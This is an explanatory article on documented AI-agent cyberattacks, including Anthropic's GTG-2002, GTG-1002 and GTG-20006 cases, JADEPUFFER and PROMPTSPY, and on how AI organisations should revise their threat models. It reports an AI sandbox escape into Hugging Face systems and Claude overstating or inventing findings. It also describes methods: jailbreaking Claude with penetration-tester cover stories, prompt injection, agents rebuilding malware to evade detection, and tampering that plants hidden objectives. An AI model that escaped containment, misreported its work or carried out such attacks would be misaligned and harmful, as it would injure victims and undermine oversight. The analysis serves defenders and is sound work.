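# Documented automated attacks and what they mean for the threat models of AI organisations

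## What is an automated attack, and what is a threat model?

An automated cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which software carries out steps that a person would otherwise do by hand. Attackers have automated parts of their work since the 1980s. Since 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to take over work that used to need a skilled person, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar system or working out why an attempt failed. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation must protect, who might attack it, how they could do it, and what would stop each kind of attack. Companies that build AI systems and research groups that study their safety have particular reason to revise their threat models, because some of the new attacks target them.

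### The stages of an intrusion

Most break-ins to a computer network follow roughly the same sequence, which security specialists call the attack stages. In an invented example, an attacker targets a company of eighty people that sells booking software to hotels. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. One machine, which staff use to connect from home, has a flaw that the software's maker fixed two months ago, but the company never installed the fix. The attacker gains first access by using the flaw to run commands on that machine. It holds nothing worth stealing, but a forgotten settings file on it contains an administrator's password, which the attacker uses to get into the file server, the backups and finally the customer database. Moving from the first compromised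 machine or account to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. The attacker then copies the customer records, encrypts the originals and leaves a note demanding money, which makes this a ransomware attack.

Specialists describe real cases in finer detail with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE sorts the methods by fourteen tactics, or aims, from reconnaissance to impact. The security vendor CyberArk describes "discovery" as trying to figure out the victim's environment, and "persistence" as trying to maintain a foothold. The table fits the fourteen tactics only loosely into four stages. For instance, attackers try to avoid detection at every stage, not only while they spread.

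| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | What software did before language models | What usually took a skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, resource development | Scanning the internet for machines and software versions | Picking a target worth the effort, building tools for it |
| First access | Initial access, execution, persistence | Guessing passwords, trying one ready-made exploit on thousands of machines | Writing a new exploit, coping with an unusual set-up |
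| Spread inside the network | Privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, command and control | Spreading a worm through one known flaw | Understanding a strange network and finding a way through it |
| Theft or damage | Collection, exfiltration, impact | Copying, encrypting or deleting files by script | Telling valuable data from worthless data, negotiating a ransom |

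The software in the third column could be very effective. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet by exploiting flaws in common network programs and trying likely passwords, and WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware in 2017. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that opportunistic hackers were already scanning broadly for unpatched systems before they had AI. But all of these programs followed a fixed plan. When a machine differed from what the programmer had foreseen, the attack on that machine failed or a person had to step in.

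*CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for teaching the use of AI in security, borrows from robotics the distinction between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, which requires adapting to situations that nobody programmed in advance. Until recently, humans had to do the adapting. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, states that traditionally only the most technically sophisticated attackers could operate across a whole intrusion.

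### Agents, scaffolds and three degrees of automation

An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools and works in steps, reading the result of each before choosing the next. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives timestamps for an agent's steps during a ransomware attack recorded by the security firm Sysdig, where Clark directs threat research. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attack's operator. The agent created an administrator account on the victim's server but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds later, it deleted the faulty account and recreated it by a different method, and the next login worked. An ordinary script would have stopped or repeated the same mistake.

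A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions and links its steps together. It turns the model's text into commands on a real machine and returns the results to the model. Guru and colleagues expect the scaffold to become a better sign of danger than the list of techniques an attacker uses. Their main example is GTG-1002, a group that got the highest possible risk score with a fairly ordinary range of techniques (GTG is Anthropic's label for groups it has seen misusing AI).

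How much of an attack the AI carries out varies a good deal, and it helps to separate three degrees.

In an AI-assisted attack, people carry out the attack and ask a model for code, text or advice. Much of the misuse Anthropic sees looks like this. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, from March 2025 to March 2026, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software and only 54 had used it for lateral movement.

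In an AI-executed attack, agents perform most of the steps while people choose the targets and approve or review the key decisions. Anthropic puts most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report at roughly this level. Agents did the reconnaissance, exploited the systems and copied out the data, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

An autonomous attack runs with no human decision between its start and its result, and an agent chooses the steps as it goes. The second condition separates these attacks from worms, which also ran unattended. A single stage of an attack can also be called autonomous, as long as the stage is named. Someone still builds the agent, pays for it and starts it.

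*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a finer scale, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Its six levels run from no tools at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. Level 2, "LLM-assisted" (using a large language model), closely matches the AI-assisted attack. Level 5 requires more than the autonomous attack defined here, because it covers all security tasks in all conditions. An agent can break into one neglected server without help and still be far from level 5.

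Statements about what AI "cannot yet" do in this field need a date. In June 2025 the same paper called full autonomy an aspirational goal and placed most real systems in the middle of the scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a real-world end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system. In July Clark described JADEPUFFER as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end. In November Google's threat analysts said that for the first time they had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

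Even in these cases, the evidence does not show that every stage was autonomous. The tool that Google found, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, identifies what the fix repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. This automates the steps up to initial access. The same server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that an exploit from this tool had led to the theft. In the JADEPUFFER case, the agent logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password. Clark did not see the agent steal the password and does not know where it came from, so a person may have supplied it.

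The split is clearest in a case of suspected Russian espionage that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it escaped detection, without waiting for a person. Elsewhere in the operation, a human operator adjusted the agents' instructions and directed their movement through victims' networks. One stage was therefore autonomous within an operation that people ran, and a single label for the whole operation would hide that difference. ATT&CK does not yet help much with this, because it has no entry for an agent chaining the stages together by itself, though Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 actions in their data into its categories.

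### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has six parts: assets, adversaries, paths, likelihood, harm and controls. For the booking company, the customer database is an asset and a ransomware gang is an adversary. The path runs from the unpatched machine through the forgotten password to the database. Likelihood is the chance that someone takes this path within, say, a year, and harm is the damage this would do to the company and its customers. Controls are whatever blocks the path or limits the harm, such as installing fixes within a week, keeping passwords out of settings files, and storing one copy of the backups offline.

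Researchers who study attacks on AI models describe the adversary more exactly. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) separates what attackers know, what they can alter or observe, and what they want. Attackers can have three goals: exposing something secret (confidentiality), making a system give wrong results while it seems to work (integrity), or making the system useless (availability).

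Likelihood and harm together give the risk. The traditional formula, which Guru and colleagues quote, is

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

Because the terms multiply, the risk is zero if any of them is zero. A serious flaw that nobody wants to exploit carries no risk, and neither does a determined attacker with no way in. The three researchers add their terms instead, because they wanted to rank accounts that deserve attention. Under the usual formula, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. The sum shows how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

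Defenders can use the traditional formula to decide whether a control is worth paying for. As an invented example, suppose the booking company puts the chance of this intrusion at 10% a year and the loss at £600,000. The expected loss is £60,000 a year. Prompt patching costs £5,000 a year in staff time and cuts the chance to 2%, so the expected loss falls to £12,000. The company should patch, because spending £5,000 reduces its expected loss by £48,000. Grosse and colleagues write that both sides reason this way, with defenders paying for a control if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent, and attackers going ahead if the gain exceeds the effort.

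Automation changes a threat model mainly by reducing the effort an attack takes. If an agent can do in an afternoon what took a skilled person a week, targets that weren't worth a week's work become worth attacking, so attacks on them become more likely even though the targets haven't changed. Clark adds that an attacker who runs the agent on a stolen account pays almost nothing. Automation also makes attacks faster, which leaves less time for controls that rely on a person noticing an alarm and acting on it.

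An organisation can also overestimate what an attacker can do. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the six attacks on AI models that researchers study most. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers could do more than is realistic, such as alter a large share of the training data or send a model enormous numbers of queries. An organisation that copies such assumptions may spend its budget defending against an exotic attack and neglect simpler weaknesses, such as a password stored in a settings file.

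### What an AI organisation has to protect

An AI laboratory has payrolls, email and customer records like any other company. It also holds things that few others have.

Model weights come first. They are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's involvement or monitoring. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use models with public weights offline and outside any oversight, and the same would be true of stolen weights. Attackers can also destroy models. Sysdig later reported that the JADEPUFFER operator had turned to ransomware that does this, and it put the cost of training a single model at upwards of $500,000, which is far less than the largest laboratories spend. An intruder might also tamper with a model during its development so that it follows a hidden objective or behaves differently when a certain trigger appears.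 Researchers have trained models with simple hidden objectives in experiments, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

The weights of pre-release models can also be stolen, and the added difficulty is that the world has not prepared for these models. Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model before offering it widely, and Guru and colleagues rate models of that kind as close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who stole such a model before its release would have it before defenders had put it to use. Safety research groups and outside testers sometimes get early access to these models, and they then also need to consider the risk of theft.

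Training methods are the knowledge of which data to train the model on, in what order, and with which adjustments. An employee can remember much of this and take it elsewhere. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is common and has legitimate uses, but Google calls it a form of intellectual property theft when someone does it to Google's models without permission.

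Evaluation sets are private collections of questions and tasks that developers and safety groups use to measure what a model can do, including anything dangerous. They lose their value as soon as they leak. If the questions end up in training data, later models score too well on them, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. An evaluation set may be the most valuable thing a small research group has if it has no large model of its own.

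Ordinary thieves also target computing budgets. Software accesses a language model with an API key, a secret string that identifies which account to bill, so anyone who steals the key can use the model at its owner's expense. The security industry calls this LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud systems to do this. Help Net Security reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and totalled $1 million in the worst.

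Lastly, an attacker could misuse the organisation's own agents. The abilities that make an agent useful to staff, such as reading internal documents, changing code and running programs, also make it useful to an attacker. The attacker may not need to break in. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Next Web reports a related warning from Google's analysts that intruders who reach an organisation's AI systems could use its internal models to find and copy sensitive information at scale, or to look for ways deeper into the network. Many companies now run such agents, but at an AI developer the agents may work on the code that trains and guards the next model.

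### Who publishes the evidence

Knowledge of these attacks comes from four kinds of source, and each sees a different part of the same event.

Only model developers see the instructions an attacker typed and what the model did with them. They see this only on their own platforms, so they can't follow an attacker who switches to a rival's model or to one running on a private machine. They also choose what to publish. Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts because those had enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse.

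Security firms, by contrast, study the victim's machines and the traces an attacker leaves there, and have to infer the rest. Clark bases his argument that a language model was behind JADEPUFFER on the speed of its corrections and the running commentary in its code, which people rarely write for commands they use once. He could not see the agent's instructions or configuration. Google is unusual in belonging to both groups. Its threat reports draw on Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of known attackers and, as CyberInsider notes, activity that its own platforms detect.

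Victims who kept good logs know best what they lost and when. They seldom know who attacked them or whether an AI system was involved, and many have legal or commercial reasons to stay quiet. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their testing environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident was exceptional because the company on the attacking side had its own records. Khaama Press's *Autonomous Cyberattacks* mentions that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports.

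Government bodies can collect reports from many victims and compel some disclosures, but their publications are often brief. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that since at least August attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available agent framework for security testing, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. International bodies mostly gather what others have found. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, contains an AI-generated summary of a press article and a disclaimer that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER, the newspaper coverage and the OECD entry all describe the same observation.

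## How does an AI agent carry out an intrusion?

In 2025 Anthropic published accounts of two intruders who had used Claude Code inside other people's networks. Claude Code is its agent for programmers, which runs on the user's machine, reads and writes files, and executes commands. The first intruder was a criminal who stole data for ransom. The second was an espionage group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group's campaign, GTG-1002, is the clearest example of how people and agents divide the work of an intrusion.

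### A forerunner: the extortion case GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the criminal case under the label GTG-2002. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal put instructions in a file that Claude Code reads in every session. The file contained preferred methods, a checklist for each new network, and a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to their employers' networks remotely. It helped the criminal collect passwords and reach central servers. When a first attempt to hide a hacking tool from antivirus software failed, it supplied other ways to disguise the tool.

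The criminal extorted the victims without encrypting anything. Claude Code read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. It also wrote "profit plans" listing other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

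Anthropic has given somewhat different accounts of who was in charge of the GTG-2002 attack. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. The August report describes Claude both as an active operator and as a source of guidance during live intrusions. In November, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop", which would place the attack somewhere between AI-assisted and AI-executed. The sample instructions and ransom notes in the August report can't be used to resolve the difference, because Anthropic labels them as simulated.

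### How GTG-1002 set up its agents

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims, and disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group's human operators chose all of the targets, which were roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

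People also built the scaffold. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called it the hardest part of the system. Once it was built, an operator could start an attack by entering a target and clicking a button. The scaffold recorded how far each attack had got, passed Claude the next task, collected the results and moved on to the next phase. Claude also divided larger jobs into narrow tasks, such as scanning a machine or testing a password, and gave each one to a sub-agent, which is another instance of the same model.

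The agents mostly used the same open-source network scanners, password crackers and database-probing programs as penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems under agreed rules. The group connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model call outside software. One connection let Claude run commands on dedicated attack machines, another operated a web browser, and a third checked whether an exploit had worked. Anthropic found little custom malware, and the group's own programming had gone into making the parts of the system work together.

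Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators had to deceive it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. The small tasks made this story easier to believe. Checking whether a password opens a certain database, for example, is routine in a penetration test. It is a crime without the owner's consent, but the task itself doesn't show whether the owner has consented.

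The deception worked long enough for the group to break into several organisations. The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Vineeta Sangaraju, a researcher at the security company Black Duck, asked in The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* whether there is any enforced limit on how much a model may do by itself in a suspicious operation.

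### From the first scan to the stolen data

During reconnaissance, Claude catalogued each target's machines, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept separate notes for each. Then it stopped and gave the operator a summary. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not test the weaknesses until a person had reviewed them.

**First access.** In Anthropic's worked example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a public web server send requests to machines that only the server can reach. Claude researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it by making the victim's server contact a machine the attackers controlled, and wrote a report for the operator. Claude's part took one to four hours, including the first steps after the break-in. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings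 and approving the attack.

Claude tested the exploit on the victim's live server before anyone approved its use. An organisation that spotted the test would have had a warning before the break-in, though only by a few minutes if the operator was at the keyboard.

**Spread inside the network.** Claude listed the internal services it could reach, pulled passwords and digital certificates from settings files, and tried them on one system after another to learn which systems each one gave access to. Guru and colleagues later described one of these intrusions in more detail. Claude passed commands through the flawed web server into the victim's cloud network, collected access keys there and used them to reach further systems. It adapted to unexpected arrangements, such as a process for signing software packages.

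Anthropic gives two accounts of the human role in lateral movement. In one passage, people authorised the use of stolen passwords. In another, they reviewed the passwords, but the agent needed their authorisation only for particularly sensitive systems. In the second account, the agent handled much more of the movement on its own.

**Theft.** The operators told Claude to search one technology company's databases for proprietary information by itself. Anthropic gives an example of a database theft in which Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied the user accounts, picked out those with the most privileges and created a hidden account for later use. Claude then sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what the group would take. Guru and colleagues describe an intrusion in which Claude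 packed up tens of thousands of internal records and a person directed the final download.

Throughout the campaign, Claude kept files on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the steps it had taken, so operators could interrupt an attack and resume it days later. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning the Claude accounts stopped the agents but did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered.

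### How much did the AI do?

Almost every figure about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and some are firmer than others.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 | Anthropic's investigation |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" | Anthropic's investigation; no exact number published |
| AI's share of the tactical work | 80–90% | Anthropic's estimate from the speed, volume and pattern of requests |
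| Human decisions | Perhaps 4–6 per hacking campaign | Anthropic's estimate |
| Requests at the peak | Thousands in total, often several per second | Anthropic's records, as corrected on 14 November 2025 |
| People needed without AI | About 10 | Klein's estimate, reported by CyberScoop |

Two of these numbers were reported incorrectly. Anthropic first wrote in its summary of the case that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day. CyberScoop reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had described about 30 attempts and only a few successes.

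The best-known figure, 80–90%, is the hardest to interpret. In the full report it is the AI's share of the tactical work (the hands-on steps of the attacks), but the summary describes it as the AI's share of "the campaign". The campaign also included choosing the targets and building the scaffold, which people did.

Anthropic inferred the share from indirect signs. Requests came at a rate of several per second, too fast for a person to write or read. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, so the company concluded that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to an operator. These are good reasons to think that no one directed every step, but they aren't enough on their own to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic has not published its calculation.

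The human share of the work also depends on what one counts. In the two examples with timings, it is roughly 3–5% of the working time, pairing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. Anthropic puts it at 10–20% of total effort. People made nearly all of the decisions to break in, to use stolen passwords on sensitive systems and to take data away. GTG-1002 was therefore an AI-executed attack, and Klein told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) similarly calls it an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" operation.

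### What went wrong for the attackers

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The human checkpoints therefore caught errors and let the group control risky steps. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

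Some of these errors are easier to fix automatically than others. An agent can discover that a password is false by trying it. The JADEPUFFER agent did something similar in 2026 when it repaired its own failed login. When a model labels a worthless document as secret, the mistake is harder to catch because there is no quick test for it, and someone who knows the subject may have to read the document.

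Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks how useful the automation was if only a small number of some 30 attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody can answer the second question, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. But a low success rate matters little to the attackers if each attempt takes a few minutes of a person's time. Five successes out of 30 would be a poor result for a team of ten but could be a very good one for a single operator, leaving aside the effort of building the scaffold.

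### The dispute over the evidence

Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. Their main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let organisations search their own records for the same intruder, and security firms normally include them in reports on new attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described.

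The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had named none of the attackers' tools. It contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity on another group with suspected Chinese links. Volexity had published indicators and explained that it thought the group used language models because of its nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the output had been. She argued that defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without seeing prompts, code samples and failures.

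Others suspected the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in its products seeming powerful, and LeCun worked for a competitor that released open models. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that its safeguards had failed for a time, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

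Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found the results hard to believe. He asked why models should do what attackers want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The Record cited an earlier 2025 study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University that supports his doubts, in which almost none of the popular models could attack a network of several machines by themselves. Part of the answer is that GTG-1002 got the same false findings as other users but had people to discard them, and its scaffold supplied planning and memory. CyberScoop adds that researchers at New York University had already built a comparable system, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available version of ChatGPT.

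The attribution to China drew separate objections. Anthropic's report attributed the campaign to China without expressing doubt or giving reasons. Klein later told CyberScoop some of the reasons. He said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the presumed interests of the Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not disclose. The working hours are weak evidence because a patient impostor could keep them too, and the overlaps would be stronger evidence if outsiders could inspect them.

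Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a state group would use Claude, a closely monitored American service, when it could have run its own models in private. She hypothesised that the attackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. A simpler possibility is that the group preferred a better model and accepted the risk of losing its accounts.

### What has answered the doubts since

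Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately shared indicators of compromise with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers Beaumont's objection for those organisations, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account.

Two US House subcommittees also took up the case at a hearing on 17 December 2025, with Logan Graham of Anthropic among the witnesses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). A hearing puts a company's account on the public record, but it is a poor way to check technical logs.

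Guru and colleagues did more to answer Easterly in their June 2026 study. They named the type of flaw that the agent exploited, the kinds of keys it stole and the point at which a person took over. They also mapped the group's activity to 30 techniques across 13 ATT&CK tactics. These details fit together, which makes the account somewhat more credible. But Klein is one of the three authors, and they worked from Anthropic's own records.

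MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue also covers the campaign, but MITRE classified Anthropic's account and did not investigate the attacks itself. MITRE added the entry in version 19, which its *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026. The entry goes through the campaign technique by technique, from scanning and exploit development to the creation of a hidden account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists the entry's sources as Anthropic's full report and Anthropic's summary.

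Comparing MITRE's entry with the later study by Guru and colleagues shows the limits of working from the published text. MITRE writes that the stolen data left the victims' networks "over Claude", whereas Guru and colleagues describe a download to the attacker's machine. MITRE is also more cautious about the culprit, calling it a likely "China nexus" espionage actor. A security team can still use the entry to check whether its own systems would detect each step. In October 2026 MITRE added more AI-related techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

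The case still rests on one company's records. It is reasonable to accept that agents performed most of the hands-on work in several real intrusions, because the later details support this and Anthropic informed victims and authorities who could have contradicted it. The percentage deserves much less confidence, but a threat model can do without it, since defenders need to know which steps ran without a person and how quickly.

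### Malware that calls a model while it runs

GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 ran their agents on their own machines and sent commands to the victims' networks. Other attackers write malware that connects the infected device to a model to get instructions.

PROMPTSPY is a backdoor for Android phones, a program that gives an attacker lasting, hidden access to the device. The security firm ESET discovered it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) analyses it. The malware first uses Android's accessibility features to turn the contents of the screen into text, including the position of every button. It sends this text to Google's Gemini model with a goal and a fixed prompt that assigns the model a harmless-sounding role. The model returns a gesture and a set of coordinates, and the malware taps or swipes there.

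Layouts differ between phones, but the model can find a button on a screen that the malware's author never saw. ESET initially found PROMPTSPY using this ability to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. Google found that the goal is separate from the fixed prompt and concluded that the author probably meant the mechanism to serve other purposes too.

The malware PROMPTSPY, which Google presents as a step towards autonomous attacks, is autonomous only in finding and pressing the right buttons. Some of its worst features don't depend on the AI model's answers. It covers the "Uninstall" button with an invisible overlay so that the victim's taps have no effect, and it can record the phone's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later.

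Two other programs request code from Gemini instead of gestures. PROMPTFLUX, which Google describes as an experiment, uses the responses to alter its own code. HONESTCUE requests ways to disguise itself while it runs, so that antivirus software looking for known patterns won't recognise it.

Unlike GTG-1002's agents, malware of this type needs the infected device to reach the model's servers and present a valid API key. A defender can therefore look for unexpected traffic to an AI service, and the model's developer can cancel the key. PROMPTSPY's author prepared for this by letting its operators send it a new key or move it to a new control server without reinstalling it.

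The evidence is also easier to check, because the prompt sits inside the program and anyone with a copy can read what the attacker asked the model to do. Both ESET and Google examined PROMPTSPY. Google has since disabled the accounts and other assets behind the operation, and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store.

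## Who runs attacks of this kind now?

The people behind GTG-1002 had to build their own scaffold. By September 2026, ten months after disclosing that campaign, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Publicly available attack frameworks had helped it spread. Anthropic's cases include a Russian espionage group, a loose set of criminals and a single activist. In the same month, Spain's data protection agency published a case that did not come from an AI company.

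### Russian espionage: GTG-20006

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which TechSpot says is also called Cozy Bear and APT29. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scans and live attacks. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organisations that the group only scanned as well as ones it broke into, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were broken into.

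The group mostly got in through phishing, tricking people into handing over a password or approving a login. Its agents researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who responded. The main trick abused a sign-in method meant for devices that can't show a normal login page. The attacker starts a login, receives a code and persuades the victim to type it into a genuine Microsoft page, which approves the attacker's session without revealing the victim's password. In its campaign against Microsoft 365 accounts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Scheduled jobs renewed the stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved.

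The agents that rebuilt the group's malware exploited a weakness in antivirus protection. When a security firm identifies a malicious program, it writes a signature, a description that lets its customers' computers recognise the file. The attackers then have to build something new, which used to require skilled labour but which GTG-20006's agents did for the group. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. It gives no timings for the rebuilds, so outsiders can't tell how close the group came to this. Altering the file helps less against defences that monitor a program's behaviour, such as reading the passwords stored in a browser.

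To reach people indirectly, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It used stolen administrator passwords to change the companies' DNS records, which tell a device which server a web address belongs to. Guests' Wi-Fi traffic then went to the group's servers, which the group used to show them fake prompts to install malware on their laptops or phones. The group combined what it stole from these devices with the hotels' guest records to decide whom to pursue further. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Spies have long targeted hotel networks, and in 2014 the security firm Kaspersky described a group called Darkhotel that attacked guests this way.

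Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) covers the same hotel attacks from the victims' side. It came out on 31 July, before Anthropic's report, and attributes the attacks to Storm-2945, Microsoft's name for a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had not yet established how the attackers first got into the hotel networks, but it suspected they used shared services, because several of the networks had similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic's account of the three suppliers fits that suspicion. The malware seems to match too, since Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc and Microsoft analysed one that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

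Microsoft also says that AI supported a significant portion of Storm-2945's operations. One clue was the detailed commentary in a password-stealing program, which included the reasons for each attempt to avoid detection. The two companies' accounts are not fully independent, because Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. But Microsoft had the malware itself and published its file fingerprints, so this case has firmer outside support than GTG-1002 had when Anthropic disclosed it.

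Much of what the group stole had military or diplomatic value. It exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took the development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, its component suppliers and the maker's unannounced product. It linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets. In North Africa, the group used stolen remote-access credentials to take over a government technology authority's central account server, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

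People chose each target and directed the agents inside victims' networks, so GTG-20006 was an AI-executed attack with some autonomous stages. Human control did not make it less dangerous. Anthropic says several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### Criminals: GTG-50014

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of hackers it suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates. The clusters used different tools and procedures, but Anthropic treats them as parts of one operation because their approaches and goals matched. The most striking figures in the case come from separate break-ins.

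One affiliate, a French speaker who used the name frkoo, looked for the passwords and access keys that programmers have for years mistakenly left inside apps anyone can download. Ten rented cloud servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code. The system checked what it found and sorted the results into a Telegram group as they came in. A second system supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. These two systems provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic connects with frkoo.

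Ordinary software can search apps for secrets without a language model, and the program frkoo used is freely available. AI probably made more difference after the break-in. An intruder with a working key still has to understand an unfamiliar network, so an obscure set-up used to give its owner some protection. According to Anthropic, agents now make such set-ups easy to understand and exploit.

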